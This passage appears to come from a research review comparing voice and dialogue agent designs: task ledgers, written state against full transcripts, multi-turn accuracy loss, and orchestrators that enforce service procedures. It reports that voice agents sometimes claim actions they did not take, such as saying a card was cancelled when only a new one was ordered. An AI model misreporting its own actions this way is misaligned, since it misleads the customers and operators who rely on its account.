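*SALMONN-duo* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the conversation continue while the second model works. The speech model has to judge, as it begins to reply, whether it can answer alone. If it hands over too little, it gets hard questions wrong, and if it hands over too much, even a greeting becomes slow and expensive. Yu and colleagues trained it with a reward that drops each time it calls the second model and no tool was needed. Results can also arrive out of order, and by then the caller may have asked for something else.

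Some of these systems have something closer to Gat's middle layer. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice agent that keeps an explicit record of task state, in which progress reports, follow-up questions and requests for permission stay linked to the task that produced them.

### Jarvis

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Jarvis*, make the strongest case that this middle layer deserves its own component. They argue that the speech model follows the conversation but cannot see the work in progress, while the background model sees only its own task. Neither is in a good position to decide what a new remark means for work that is already under way. They list ways this goes wrong:

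- The agent presents the first draft of a game after the user has asked for a different theme.
- "Make it sixty dollars" changes the game instead of the snack budget.
- The agent carries out a plan it made before the user corrected the order number.
- The user cuts an answer off halfway, but the system records it as delivered.
- "Only sixty tonight" overwrites the user's usual budget of forty.

All of these are versions of Gat's out-of-date record, and the agent can make them even if it understood every word.

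Jarvis keeps a ledger of tasks, each with a version number. If the user changes the game, version 2 becomes version 3, and the program discards any result that later arrives for version 2. When the user says something new, code reads the ledger and writes out the possible operations, such as "change version 1 of the snack plan" or "change version 3 of the game". A small decision model called JEV gives each option a probability. With $O_t$ for the options and $s_t$ for the conversation and tasks so far, the program takes the most probable one:

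$$o^* = \arg\max_{o \in O_t} p(o \mid s_t), \quad \text{and carries it out only if } p(o^* \mid s_t) \ge 0.8$$

Below 0.8, the program leaves every task unchanged and passes the remark to a background language model, which answers it or asks the user a question. JEV can only choose from the list, so it cannot name a task that does not exist. If a version changes while JEV is choosing, the choice has no effect. The program also compares each plan with the latest conversation before carrying it out, and marks an answer as delivered only when the user's device reports playing it in full.

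To measure what this adds, Wang and colleagues changed only the software between the speech model and the background model. They kept the same models and the same method for deciding which remarks to hand over. The alternative was Qwen Audio Agent, an open-source program that also tracks tasks and supports cancellation. The table shows how many τ-Voice tasks each combination solved.

| Speech model | Software | Airline (50) | Retail (114) | Telecom (114) | All (278) |
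|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realtime-Venus-Audio | Qwen Audio Agent | 23 | 6 | 0 | 29 |
| Realtime-Venus-Audio | Jarvis | 35 | 77 | 80 | 192 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Qwen Audio Agent | 23 | 6 | 0 | 29 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Jarvis | 23 | 6 | 9 | 38 |
| VoiceChat-11B | Qwen Audio Agent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| VoiceChat-11B | Jarvis | 23 | 6 | 4 | 33 |

The rise from 29 to 192 is the main result, but it occurred with only one of the three speech models. With MiniCPM-o, Jarvis solved nine more tasks, all in telecom.

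The repeated scores of 23 airline tasks and 6 retail tasks are also suspicious. τ-Voice checks the final state of a database, so an agent that changes nothing can pass any task that requires no change. Qwen Audio Agent, whichever speech model it used, solved none of the hardest tasks, which require a change to the database. An agent that did nothing would therefore probably pass close to 29 tasks. That is about 10% of the total, well below the 26% that Ray and colleagues found for the weakest single speech model in realistic conditions, so the sixfold improvement is over a baseline that barely worked.

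It is unclear why Jarvis did so much better with Realtime-Venus-Audio. That model used a component that Wang and colleagues had trained, partly on telephone-quality speech and spelled-out names, to decide when to hand over a remark. The other two models used simpler methods. Good handovers and good coordination may each help little without the other, but the experiment changes the speech model and the handover method together, so it cannot separate their effects.

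Jarvis's advantage was steadier on a second benchmark, which has 100 recordings of people making requests that need several tools. Under exact matching of the answers, Jarvis passed 8 to 10 more recordings than Qwen Audio Agent with every speech model. Under looser matching, the gain with Realtime-Venus-Audio shrinks from 10 recordings to 4. Much of the difference came from requests that went unanswered. With Realtime-Venus-Audio, Qwen Audio Agent gave an audible response to 68 recordings and Jarvis to 97.

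These scores provide little evidence about whether the ledger prevents the listed failures, because simulated callers rarely change a request while the agent is working on it. So Wang and colleagues wrote 80 scripts in which the user changes, cancels or interrupts something at an awkward moment, and ran each three times. The full program handled all 240 runs correctly. Without the check on late results, an outdated answer reached the speaker in 72 runs. Without the check on plans, the agent also took the outdated action in 72 runs. Without playback reports, the program recorded 36 answers as delivered when the user had not fully heard them. The scripts specified how the system should interpret each remark, so they tested the code, not JEV's judgement.

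In a separate test, JEV returned a correct and confident choice within one second in 91% of 576 calls. Two general language models choosing from the same options never did, since they typically needed 1.6 and 3.1 seconds. Speed matters because a cancellation has no effect if it arrives after the work has finished, and Gat's rule that a sequencer must not do anything slow has the same rationale. Even JEV stopped the outdated work in time in only 150 of 224 replays, compared with 77 for the better of the two language models.

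On the public τ-Voice leaderboard, Jarvis averages 69.2% across the three subject areas. Two systems rank above it, GPT Live 1 with GPT-6 Astra in the background (81.7%) and Pine Voice Preview (75.4%). Like Jarvis, both pair a fast speech model with a slower reasoning model. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which the leaderboard lists as an ordinary real-time speech model, scores 67.3%, so at least one single-model product comes close to Jarvis. The comparison between Jarvis and the other entries is approximate because Wang and colleagues ran their own simulated caller.

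### Does the software between the models matter?

Meyer and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested agents on 100 scenarios about freezing or replacing bank cards, running each scenario three times. Two open-source frameworks, Pipecat and LiveKit Agents, completed 71.0% and 70.3% of calls with the same speech recogniser, language model and synthesiser. Pipecat completed 43.0% with a different set of models, all from NVIDIA. Part of that 28-point drop came from a synthesiser that failed to start, but the gap was still 22.7 points among calls that the agent answered.

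The two studies are compatible because the software they test does different things. Pipecat and LiveKit do much the same job of moving audio and text along a chain, while Jarvis also records the work in progress and checks against that record. Swapping one chain framework for another makes little difference to task completion, at least on this benchmark, but it affects how calls feel. Vapi, a third framework with nearly the same models, completed 69.3% of calls but interrupted the caller 54 times per 100 calls, compared with 7 for LiveKit.

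### What running in parallel costs

The most obvious drawback is the number of parts. Besides its speech model, Jarvis needs a trained component to decide on handovers, a separate recogniser, a decision model, up to three background workers, the ledger, and software that tracks playback. A request that the handover component misses never reaches any of the others. The robot-teaching agent of Garcia and colleagues has far fewer parts, and its errors are much easier to reproduce because it does only one thing at a time. Bugs that depend on timing may appear only when a user speaks at a particular moment, so Wang and colleagues had to write special scripts to find them.

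Talking while the slow work runs also does not make that work faster. In Jarvis, the background worker typically takes 4.6 seconds to finish using its tools, and the speech model takes another 2.7 seconds to start speaking the result. The caller can keep talking during this time, but a caller who only wants the answer still has to wait for it.

Separating the part of an agent that talks from the part that acts creates more opportunities for its words and actions to conflict. Voice agents already make claims that their actions do not support, and Meyer and colleagues found at least 27 such cases. In one, an agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending card and ordered a new one, when it had only placed the order. A speech model that says "I'm on it" before the background model has started is also making a claim that no action yet supports, so the system has to notify it if the work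 fails.

Talking and planning at the same time does not require two models. *RUBATO* (2026) describes a single speech model that listens, speaks and reasons on separate clocks, so faster hardware lets it reason more in the same stretch of conversation. It criticizes two-model designs because the speech model must still produce audio on time while also writing messages to the other model. A single model of this kind receives a caller's correction immediately, without needing to pass it to a second component. But nothing outside the model stops it from finishing the plan it had already begun.

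## Whether separate detection and a written state still help a language model

Staged designs are based on the concern that a language model working alone will misread what the user wants or lose track of it as the conversation goes on. Supporters of single-model generation think current models can understand and track what the user wants well enough in one call. Researchers have tested this by giving a model an intent label or a written state and checking whether its output improves.

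### An intent label before the reply

*Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (Bolshinsky, Kupiec and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of answering customers, using two datasets. BiToD has over 7,000 conversations in English and Chinese about services such as hotels and restaurants. Bitext has 26,872 synthetic customer-service questions, each with a model answer and one of 27 intents. A one-step system gets only the customer's words, while a two-step system also gets an intent label in its prompt, such as "[Intent: Account Recovery]".

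They scored the replies mainly with BERTScore, which compares a reply with a reference answer. BERT, an older language model, turns each token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The metric then matches each token with the most similar one in the other text. For a reply with token vectors $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ and a reference with vectors $y_1, \ldots, y_n$:

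$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \max_j \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \max_i \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score $F$ is close to 1 when the two texts mean nearly the same thing.

| Source of the label | Writer of the reply | Correct labels (BiToD, Bitext) | BERTScore (BiToD, Bitext) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | GPT-4o | | 0.80, 0.80 |
| the dataset's own labels | GPT-4o | all | 0.81, 0.81 |
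| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 85%, 85% | 0.80, 0.79 |
| trained classifier | GPT-4o | 99%, 98% | 0.81, 0.81 |
| none | trained T5 | | 0.86, 0.86 |
| trained classifier | trained T5 | 99%, 98% | 0.87, 0.87 |

Even perfect labels raised GPT-4o's score by only 0.01. They raised the score of T5, a much smaller model that Bolshinsky and colleagues trained on these datasets, by the same amount. Training mattered far more, since T5 scored about 0.06 higher than GPT-4o with or without labels. That gap probably reflects style as much as quality, because T5 had learned to write like the reference answers.

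Bolshinsky and colleagues conclude that intent recognition consistently leads to better replies, including higher task success. Their results table does not support so strong a claim, because the differences are tiny and have no error margins. The paper also omits the task success rates and human ratings that it promises. BERTScore can't substitute for task success, because it would score "Your table is booked for 7 pm" and "Your table is booked for 9 pm" as nearly identical, though one of them gives the customer the wrong time.

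The experiment also uses the label only as a hint to the model that writes the reply. In Genie or Rasa's flows, the detection output determines which form a program opens or which transfer it starts. GPT-4o may not need the hint, but the program still needs output it can read. A single label can also lose information, as in Bolshinsky and colleagues' example of a customer who wants to update an address and check whether a payment went through. A classifier that returns one intent misses one of these requests, while a language model can handle both.

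### Requests that arrive in pieces

Bitext's questions are complete in one message. People often start with a vague request and add the details later, and language models do much worse in these conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split the instructions for 600 tasks into pieces. The tasks were of six kinds, including writing code, querying databases, calling software tools and solving arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and mentions the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A second language model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn.

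"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models ten times on each task. The average score was 90 out of 100 with the original instruction and 65 when the instruction was split into pieces and sent over several turns. When the user sent all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, models kept about 95% of their original score, so splitting the instruction lost little information. The paper reports an average fall of 39%, which is larger than the 28% fall from 90 to 65 because it averages the relative falls on each task, and some tasks had low scores to begin with.

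Most of the decline in performance came from inconsistency. A model's best runs were only 16% worse over several turns, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to give a complete answer before they had all the facts, guess at what was missing, and then build on that answer when they received the rest.

Newer models have improved but still have the problem. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on recent models. The drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B, a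 small open model.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found a much larger fall. Their eight models averaged 91.7% when the task came in one message and 55.4% when it came over several turns. The results depended heavily on the kind of task:

| | Code | Arithmetic | Databases | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | 96% | 95% | 94% | 87% |
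| GPT-5.6 Luna, several turns | 93% | 77% | 43% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, one message | 97% | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, several turns | 88% | 65% | 42% | 51% |

The database results look suspicious because five of the eight models, from an open Gemma model to Claude Sonnet 5, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks over several turns. Models of such different strength should not score almost the same, so the tasks or the scoring may set a ceiling. Chen and colleagues also score only the last reply, whereas Laban and Hayashi end a conversation as soon as the model gives a correct answer, which is more lenient. Scores fall much less on code, which may better indicate how the strongest models will develop, since developers train them heavily on long coding sessions.

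Other tests from 2026 also found a drop, but its size varied. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found it both when models answered from memory and when they could search documents. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of models that use tools in conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. This drop of about 6 points may not measure how much relying on earlier turns hurts performance, because the judge did not see the evidence from earlier requests and could mark reused facts as unsupported.

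### What the transcript does to the model

A single model's transcript contains everything said in the conversation, including guesses and abandoned plans. Li and colleagues tested how much the model's own earlier replies contribute. In finished conversations, they replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write the final answer again.

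On tasks with a right or wrong answer, blanking the earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The average score across all six kinds of task rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, because some kinds improved and others got worse. Tool calling improved by 0.223, while code got worse by 0.133, probably because earlier replies contain the draft program that the user wants extended. Some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway, so Li and colleagues also had Qwen3-14B answer again in 40 conversations with the history untouched. Blanking the replies scored 0.36 higher than this. The researchers selected those 40 from conversations that had gone badly, so 0.36 overstates the gain for a typical user.

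Language models also make more mistakes when users change their minds. In one of the problems that Chen and colleagues use, the user is buying 4 bags, suggests making it 2, and then decides to stay with 4, so the right answer is still the price of 4 bags, $300. Across their tasks, a suggestion that the user then withdrew lowered accuracy by 8.1 points compared with the same conversation without it. An accepted change lowered it by 5.6 points, and two harmless questions about a requirement lowered it by 4.4 points. The wrong answers often contained the rejected or replaced value. A withdrawn suggestion still lowered accuracy by 7.5 points when the whole exchange was in a single message, so the number of turns cannot be the only cause.

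*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) describes a similar failure in Gemini 3.1 Pro. After a user had revised a price several times, the model reported an old price that still appeared in its earlier replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more consistent. This failure is close to Gat's out-of-date record, except that the old value remains beside the new one and the model has to choose between them. A state with one field for the price would hold only the latest price, provided the update had worked.

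Training might fix some of this without any outside record. Chen and colleagues trained four small open models on full conversations to match the answers that the same models gave to a clean, one-message statement of the task. The clean statement included a change only if the user had accepted it. Accuracy rose by 10.8 points on average, and the trained models need only the conversation as input.

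### Adding a written state

A written state can only help if its entries are right. Hudeček and Dušek's 2023 study, as Bolshinsky and colleagues summarise it, found that the language models of the time often completed booking conversations successfully, but sometimes mixed up dates or names and recorded the user's details less accurately than specialised systems did. Those models are long out of date, so the finding is more useful for explaining why developers kept separate trackers than for deciding what to do now.

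The simplest written state repeats what the user has said. Laban and Hayashi tried this by having each new user message restate all the earlier ones. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 65.3 and GPT-4o-mini's from 50.4 to 61.8, recovering 18% and 31% of what each had lost. The gain may have been small because the model's own premature answers were still in the transcript.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, added a separate model call that reads the transcript and rewrites it as one complete request. The model doing the work sees only that request. In the terms used for staged architectures, the first call does detection and state update together.

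| | One message | Several turns | Several turns, with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The rewriting recovered more than half of the loss for all three models. This is the best evidence for a separate step, because the scores measure correct answers and one of the models was strong. But the rewriting call followed rules that another model had written from examples in the same benchmark, which paired failed conversations with the original one-message instructions. One rule was to collect facts only from the user's messages. Rules learned from one simulated user may not suit real people, who often refer back to something the assistant said.

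A written record without such rules helped much less. For GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation raised the average only from 53.6 to 54.7 and made database queries worse. A commercial-style memory that stores facts about the user reached 56.5. A summary may just carry the assistant's guesses forward.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models cannot close the gap, because no model can recover information that users leave out. This would be true of a customer who never mentions a budget, but it explains these results poorly. By the last turn the simulated user has stated every requirement, and models do well when they get the same requirements as a list. Newer models also lose less performance on code, which suggests that capability helps.

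### StateAct with and without its state

The tests described so far change the model's input, whereas StateAct has the model write a state itself immediately before acting. Rozanov and Rei removed parts of the model's output one at a time to see which mattered. The figures below are the share of tasks completed, averaged over five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| What the model writes before acting | Household tasks | Shopping | Crafting |
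|---|---|---|---|
| thought | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| state and thought | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| goal and thought | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| goal, state and thought | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

With the goal line, adding the state raised the score by 0.10 in shopping and by 0.01 in the other two tasks (last two rows). Without the goal line, adding the state lowered the shopping score by 0.08 and raised the crafting score by 0.11. If tracking state really helped, its effect shouldn't change direction depending on whether the model also repeats its goal. In the household tasks, nearly all of the improvement came from the reminder of the goal.

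In household tasks with GPT-3.5, the agent took an average of 19.1 steps with the written state and 22.5 without it. But these results come from old and mostly small models doing simulated chores, with no user who might change their mind, so they are weak evidence about a current model talking to a customer.

### ARGUS and simulated users

A more recent test does involve conversation, but the language model plays the customer. Developers use simulated customers to test and train service agents, and a simulator has to remember its own goals over a long call. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps these goals on an agenda, a stack with the current task on top. On each turn, one model call chooses whether to add a task, remove a finished one, modify one, or leave the agenda alone, and code applies the choice. A second call then writes what the customer says, using the updated agenda,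 the original goal and the conversation.

Suppose the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a clicky, full-size, backlit one, and will accept one without a backlight if nothing else fits. The fallback stays inactive until the agent reports that no keyboard meets all three requirements. The first call then modifies the task. A customer simulator without an agenda might mention the fallback in its opening message, which would make the agent's job easier than it should be.

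Zheng and colleagues tested six open models as simulated customers in a shop, an airline and the booking services of MultiWOZ. Another language model judged each simulated customer on faithfulness to the facts, obedience to instructions, pursuit of the goal and correct format. The harmonic mean of the four gives a score out of 100. ARGUS beat a plain simulator using the same model in 15 of the 18 comparisons. With the largest model, which has 235 billion parameters, the score in the shop rose from 73.1 to 91.3. Averaged over the three settings, this model gained about 11 points and the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, gained about 10, so within this range stronger models still benefited from the agenda.

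Part of ARGUS's gain came from turning the customer's goal into a structured list and giving the model more detailed rules. When Zheng and colleagues gave the plain simulator the same list and rules, but no agenda, one 30-billion-parameter model's score in the shop setting rose from 65.1 to 78.0, compared with 85.6 for ARGUS. So about 60% of that improvement needed no state tracking. For Gemma 3, the share was a little under half. The score also depends on things like ending the call with the exact stop signal, which has little to do with remembering goals.

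The form of the state also mattered. UGST, an earlier method in which a model rewrites a text description of the customer's progress on every turn, scored below the plain simulator in 14 of the 18 comparisons. A model has fewer chances to damage the record when it is limited to four fixed operations than when it writes a new description each turn.

Results for task success, meaning that the service agent completed what the simulated customer wanted, are less clear. With ARGUS, success rose for all six models in the shop but fell for four of the six in the airline setting. A fall is not necessarily bad, since a customer who doesn't leak hints is harder to serve. Zheng and colleagues found that the simulated customer had broken a rule in roughly half or more of the successes with other simulators, compared with a third for ARGUS. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that the experiment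 shows only that a written state helps a model keep to a script, not whether it helps an agent finish its tasks.

### A short record or the full transcript

A written state could help because it is short and sits near the end of the input, just before the model makes its decision. Laban and Hayashi found that models gave too much weight to the first and last turns of a conversation and neglected those in between, and a compact list of settled facts would counter this. Position does not explain everything, because when Li and colleagues blanked one earlier reply at a time, the reply's distance from the final request had almost no relation to how much the answer improved. A state that replaces the transcript also removes wrong guesses and abandoned plans, and the results of Li, Chen and Liu and their colleagues suggest that removing these matters more than brevity.

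The full transcript helps because nobody can predict every detail that will matter. For example, coding performance dropped when the model's earlier replies were removed, and Genie failed to recall a course that it had just listed. A designer can add a field to the state for each such case, but only after somebody has noticed it. Keeping both the state and the transcript avoids this loss but leaves the misleading material in view.

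None of these experiments tests a strong current model on a real service conversation, with and without a written state, and checks whether the customer got what they asked for. A test that settled the question would run the same model with at least three inputs: the transcript, the transcript plus a state, and the state plus only the latest exchange. If the second did better than the first, a short recent record would be useful even alongside the transcript. If the third did better than the second, old material in the transcript would be hurting the model's performance. If it did worse, the state would be missing something important.

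The ARGUS controls show that all versions would need equally detailed instructions and an equally well-organised description of the task. The simulated customers should change their minds, withdraw suggestions and mention things that no field covers, such as a guest's wheelchair. Scores should be based on the final contents of the booking database. A fourth version, given a state corrected by hand, would show how much of the error comes from wrong entries and how much from the model failing to use correct ones, much as the perfect labels did for intent.

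Such a test would also need to be large, because results vary so much between runs. If the model alone completed 70% of tasks, reliably detecting an increase to 75% with a written state would take about 1,250 independent conversations for each version.

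## Which design follows a procedure more reliably

Following a procedure means taking the required steps in order, even when a step fails or the customer tries to jump ahead. An agent can remember everything a customer said and still skip a required identity check. Three teams compared the two designs by building both for the same job. Garcia et al. and Balaji et al. found that agents followed the procedure better when code outside the model controlled the steps. Dennis et al. found that an orchestrator made the agent worse on all three procedures they tested.

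### Small models guiding a robot's teacher

Garcia and colleagues tested their two agents, which guide an operator through recording demonstrations for a robot arm, on 166 turns per model. They ran six models in eight configurations, with the two Qwen3 models run both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. A human reviewer marked whether each chosen action was right.

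The paper reports accuracy in each of five scenarios and their average. The scenarios differ greatly in length, so the table also gives the number of turns with the right action, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Model | Right actions out of 166, single prompt | Right actions out of 166, staged agent | Published average gain | Extra seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 83 | 93 | 0.04 | 4.9 |
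| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 101 | 154 | 0.30 | 4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 123 | 139 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 134 | 149 | 0.12 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 143 | 152 | 0.05 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 121 | 149 | 0.12 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, thinking | 149 | 152 | 0.01 | 39.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 143 | 146 | 0.05 | 45.3 |

The staged agent helped LLaMA 3.1 8B a great deal. It helped Qwen3 14B in thinking mode and GPT-OSS 20B by three turns each, but the operator waited 39 and 45 seconds longer for every reply, respectively. These delays come from a workstation with 12 GB of graphics memory, so better hardware would shorten them.

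Across the 40 pairings of a configuration with a scenario, the staged agent chose the right action more often in 29, equally often in four and less often in seven:

| Scenario | Turns | Configuration | Single prompt | Staged agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator is unsure what to do | 16 | LLaMA 3.2 3B | 13 | 10 |
| Operator is unsure what to do | 16 | Qwen3 14B | 14 | 13 |
| Operator is unsure what to do | 16 | Qwen3 14B, thinking | 15 | 13 |
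| Invalid actions and order errors | 28 | LLaMA 3.2 3B | 24 | 18 |
| Invalid actions and order errors | 28 | Qwen3 8B, thinking | 26 | 24 |
| Several series in one session | 58 | GPT-OSS 20B | 54 | 48 |
| Vague replies and attempts to manipulate the agent | 45 | Qwen3 14B, thinking | 42 | 40 |

Some of these losses mean little, because a single turn in a 16-turn scenario is worth six percentage points and one wrong action can cause another. But LLaMA 3.2 3B's loss on order errors counts against the staged design, since catching those errors is what the code is mainly for. The code can reject a wrong action but cannot supply the right one, so a model too weak to identify what the operator wants may gain little from it. GPT-OSS 20B's loss is also surprising, because an outside record should help most in long sessions.

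### JourneyBench and exact tool sequences

Balaji and colleagues work at Observe.AI, which builds voice agents for contact centres. To make their benchmark, JourneyBench, they had a language model draft ten customer-service procedures. Five contact-centre workers reviewed each one and unanimously approved four. The benchmark uses three of those four, for an online shop, a loan application and a telecoms company. GPT-4o simulates the customer in 703 test conversations.

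Each conversation has an expected sequence of tool calls, such as checking the applicant's identity, fetching a credit report and assessing the risk. The score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i E_i} & \text{if the agent's calls match the expected sequence exactly} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $E_i$ is the number of details that call $i$ needs and $C_i$ is how many the agent filled in correctly. If the sequence needs five details and the agent gets four right, it scores 0.8. If it makes one extra call, or swaps two, it scores 0.

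Some test conversations run smoothly, while in others a tool returns an error or the customer lacks a required detail. Each cell below gives the score with the whole procedure in one prompt, then the score with the orchestrator.

| Model | Nothing goes wrong | A tool fails | A detail is missing | Average over the three businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 → 0.873 | 0.511 → 0.857 | 0.309 → 0.530 | 0.564 → 0.717 |
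| GPT-4o-mini | 0.720 → 0.718 | 0.326 → 0.816 | 0.263 → 0.414 | 0.437 → 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 → 0.504 | 0.285 → 0.776 | 0.240 → 0.453 | 0.253 → 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 → 0.311 | 0.264 → 0.345 | 0.256 → 0.332 | 0.252 → 0.330 |

The orchestrator improved the two GPT models' results only in conversations where something went wrong, and made no difference otherwise.

In one of these conversations, the tool that verifies the customer failed with a server error. The customer said that was fine and asked whether there was an outage downtown. GPT-4o with the single prompt looked it up and reported one. The orchestrated GPT-4o-mini replied that it had no tool for this. That was true, because the orchestrator supplies only the tools for the current step and the conversation had not got past verification. The orchestrator did better here because it withheld the tool, which works however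 well the model understands the rule that verification comes first.

The customer might well have preferred the first answer, since the outage was not confidential. But the procedure required verification first, and answering before a required check would be serious in a loan application. The single prompt stated that later sections were accessible only if the earlier condition held. However, it also repeatedly told the model to act on the user's requests, and a model could reasonably have treated the question about the outage as one. A better-worded prompt might have narrowed the gap between the two designs.

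When a tool fails, the benchmark's expected sequence of calls stops there, so an agent that reliably stops has fewer calls to get right. This is probably why the orchestrated GPT-4o-mini scored higher with a broken tool (0.816) than with working ones (0.718). Mistakes by the simulated customer also lower the scores of both designs. It sometimes invented a detail it was supposed to lack. In one conversation it said it would pay by credit card, although its instructions gave no payment method, and the agent then made a call that should not have happened.

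### The whole procedure in the prompt

Dennis and colleagues ran 200 conversations per design on each of three procedures: travel booking, Zoom support and insurance claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the agent in both designs. Claude Sonnet also played the customer and scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without being told which design had produced it. A conversation counted as a failure if it scored 3 or less for completing the procedure.

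| | Travel booking | Zoom support | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, procedure in the prompt | 11.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Failures, orchestrator | 24% | 9% | 17% |

Under the judge's instructions, a conversation scores 3 if it gets through the middle stages but "fizzled without a clear endpoint", so some of these failures are conversations that did not reach a clear end. In travel booking, the orchestrated agent tended to stop too early or to alternate repeatedly between assessing the request and asking for more information. In insurance claims, if the orchestrator chose the wrong claim type at the start, the agent asked the wrong questions and then made the wrong decision about cover.

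A Claude judge may favour text that Claude wrote freely over text that Claude wrote to a template, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score all 1,200 conversations again. Claude had scored the single prompt higher on all 15 combinations of criterion and procedure. GPT-4.1 scored it significantly higher on 11, and scored the orchestrator significantly higher on none. The gap in how natural the conversations sounded almost disappeared, and the gap in completing the procedure roughly halved for travel and insurance. The single prompt's advantage therefore seems to hold with both judges, but its size depends on the judge. The failure rates in the table come from Claude's scores alone.

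Claude's scores also show signs of saturation. It was instructed to give 5s rarely, but it gave the single-prompt conversations an average of 5.00 for naturalness on all three procedures.

### Do stronger models need less control?

The simplest way to reconcile the three studies is that only weak models need outside control. The models in the Garcia study had 3 to 20 billion parameters, the best one in JourneyBench was GPT-4o from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a leading model when it came out in September 2025. This order fits the explanation, as does the robot study, where the configurations that did best alone gained least from outside control.

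Research on coding agents shows a similar trend. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares harnesses, the programs that run a model in a loop and give it tools. A more elaborate harness generally added less as the model improved. But the trend may depend on the task. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a comparison of two of the same harnesses across ten models, in which the gains shrank on fixing reported bugs but grew on open-ended work in a code repository.

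Zhang and colleagues give the cleanest measurement, because they kept the model, the rules and the test episodes the same and changed only how strongly a stored state acted on the agent. Each episode lasts 44 turns and succeeds only if the agent does every step it should exactly once and nothing it shouldn't. These are the success rates for 15-step projects, with 128 episodes behind each figure:

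| What the agent gets | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 32% | 50% | 63% |
| Checklist of every step's status | 36% | 59% | 88% |
| Directive for the current request | 75% | 87% | 95% |
| Directive, plus a gate that refuses forbidden actions | 97% | 98% | 93% |

The gate's results barely change across the columns, while the results in the rows above it improve with stronger models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, was tested with reasoning switched on and only the transcript to work from. It succeeded in all 32 episodes when its instructions specified that each step happens once, and in 16 of 32 without that sentence. Clear instructions were enough for this model to follow the procedure without the gate.

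So model strength explains only part of the disagreement, because a newer model than the one Dennis and colleagues used still gained a lot from outside tracking. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested GPT 5.4, released in March 2026, on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent with tools that change a database must obey a written policy. The system first turns the policy into a graph of steps. After each customer message, a separate model call, the verifier, finds the first step the conversation has not yet satisfied and tells the agent what to do about it. Code stores the position in the graph between turns.

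They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The figures are the share of tasks that the agent got right in all four of four attempts:

| | Agent alone, with the written policy | Agent with the graph in its own prompt | Verifier without the graph | Verifier with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.620 |
| Retail (40 tasks) | 0.575 | 0.350 | 0.575 | 0.725 |
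| Telecoms (40 tasks) | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.350 | 0.675 |

The design in the second column is similar to the one that performed best in Dennis and colleagues' study, but here it always performed well below the full system. In retail, it did worse than an agent with no graph.

On the full set of 114 retail tasks, the verifier raised the score only from 0.596 to 0.614, which could easily be chance. The telecoms improvement held up on that domain's own 114 tasks, where the score rose from 0.193 to 0.614. Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the telecoms policy's requirements have to happen in a particular order, compared with under 5% for the other two policies. Telecoms support involves long chains of diagnosing a fault, telling the customer what to try and checking whether it worked, and a model that decides well at each turn can still lose track of which step it is on.

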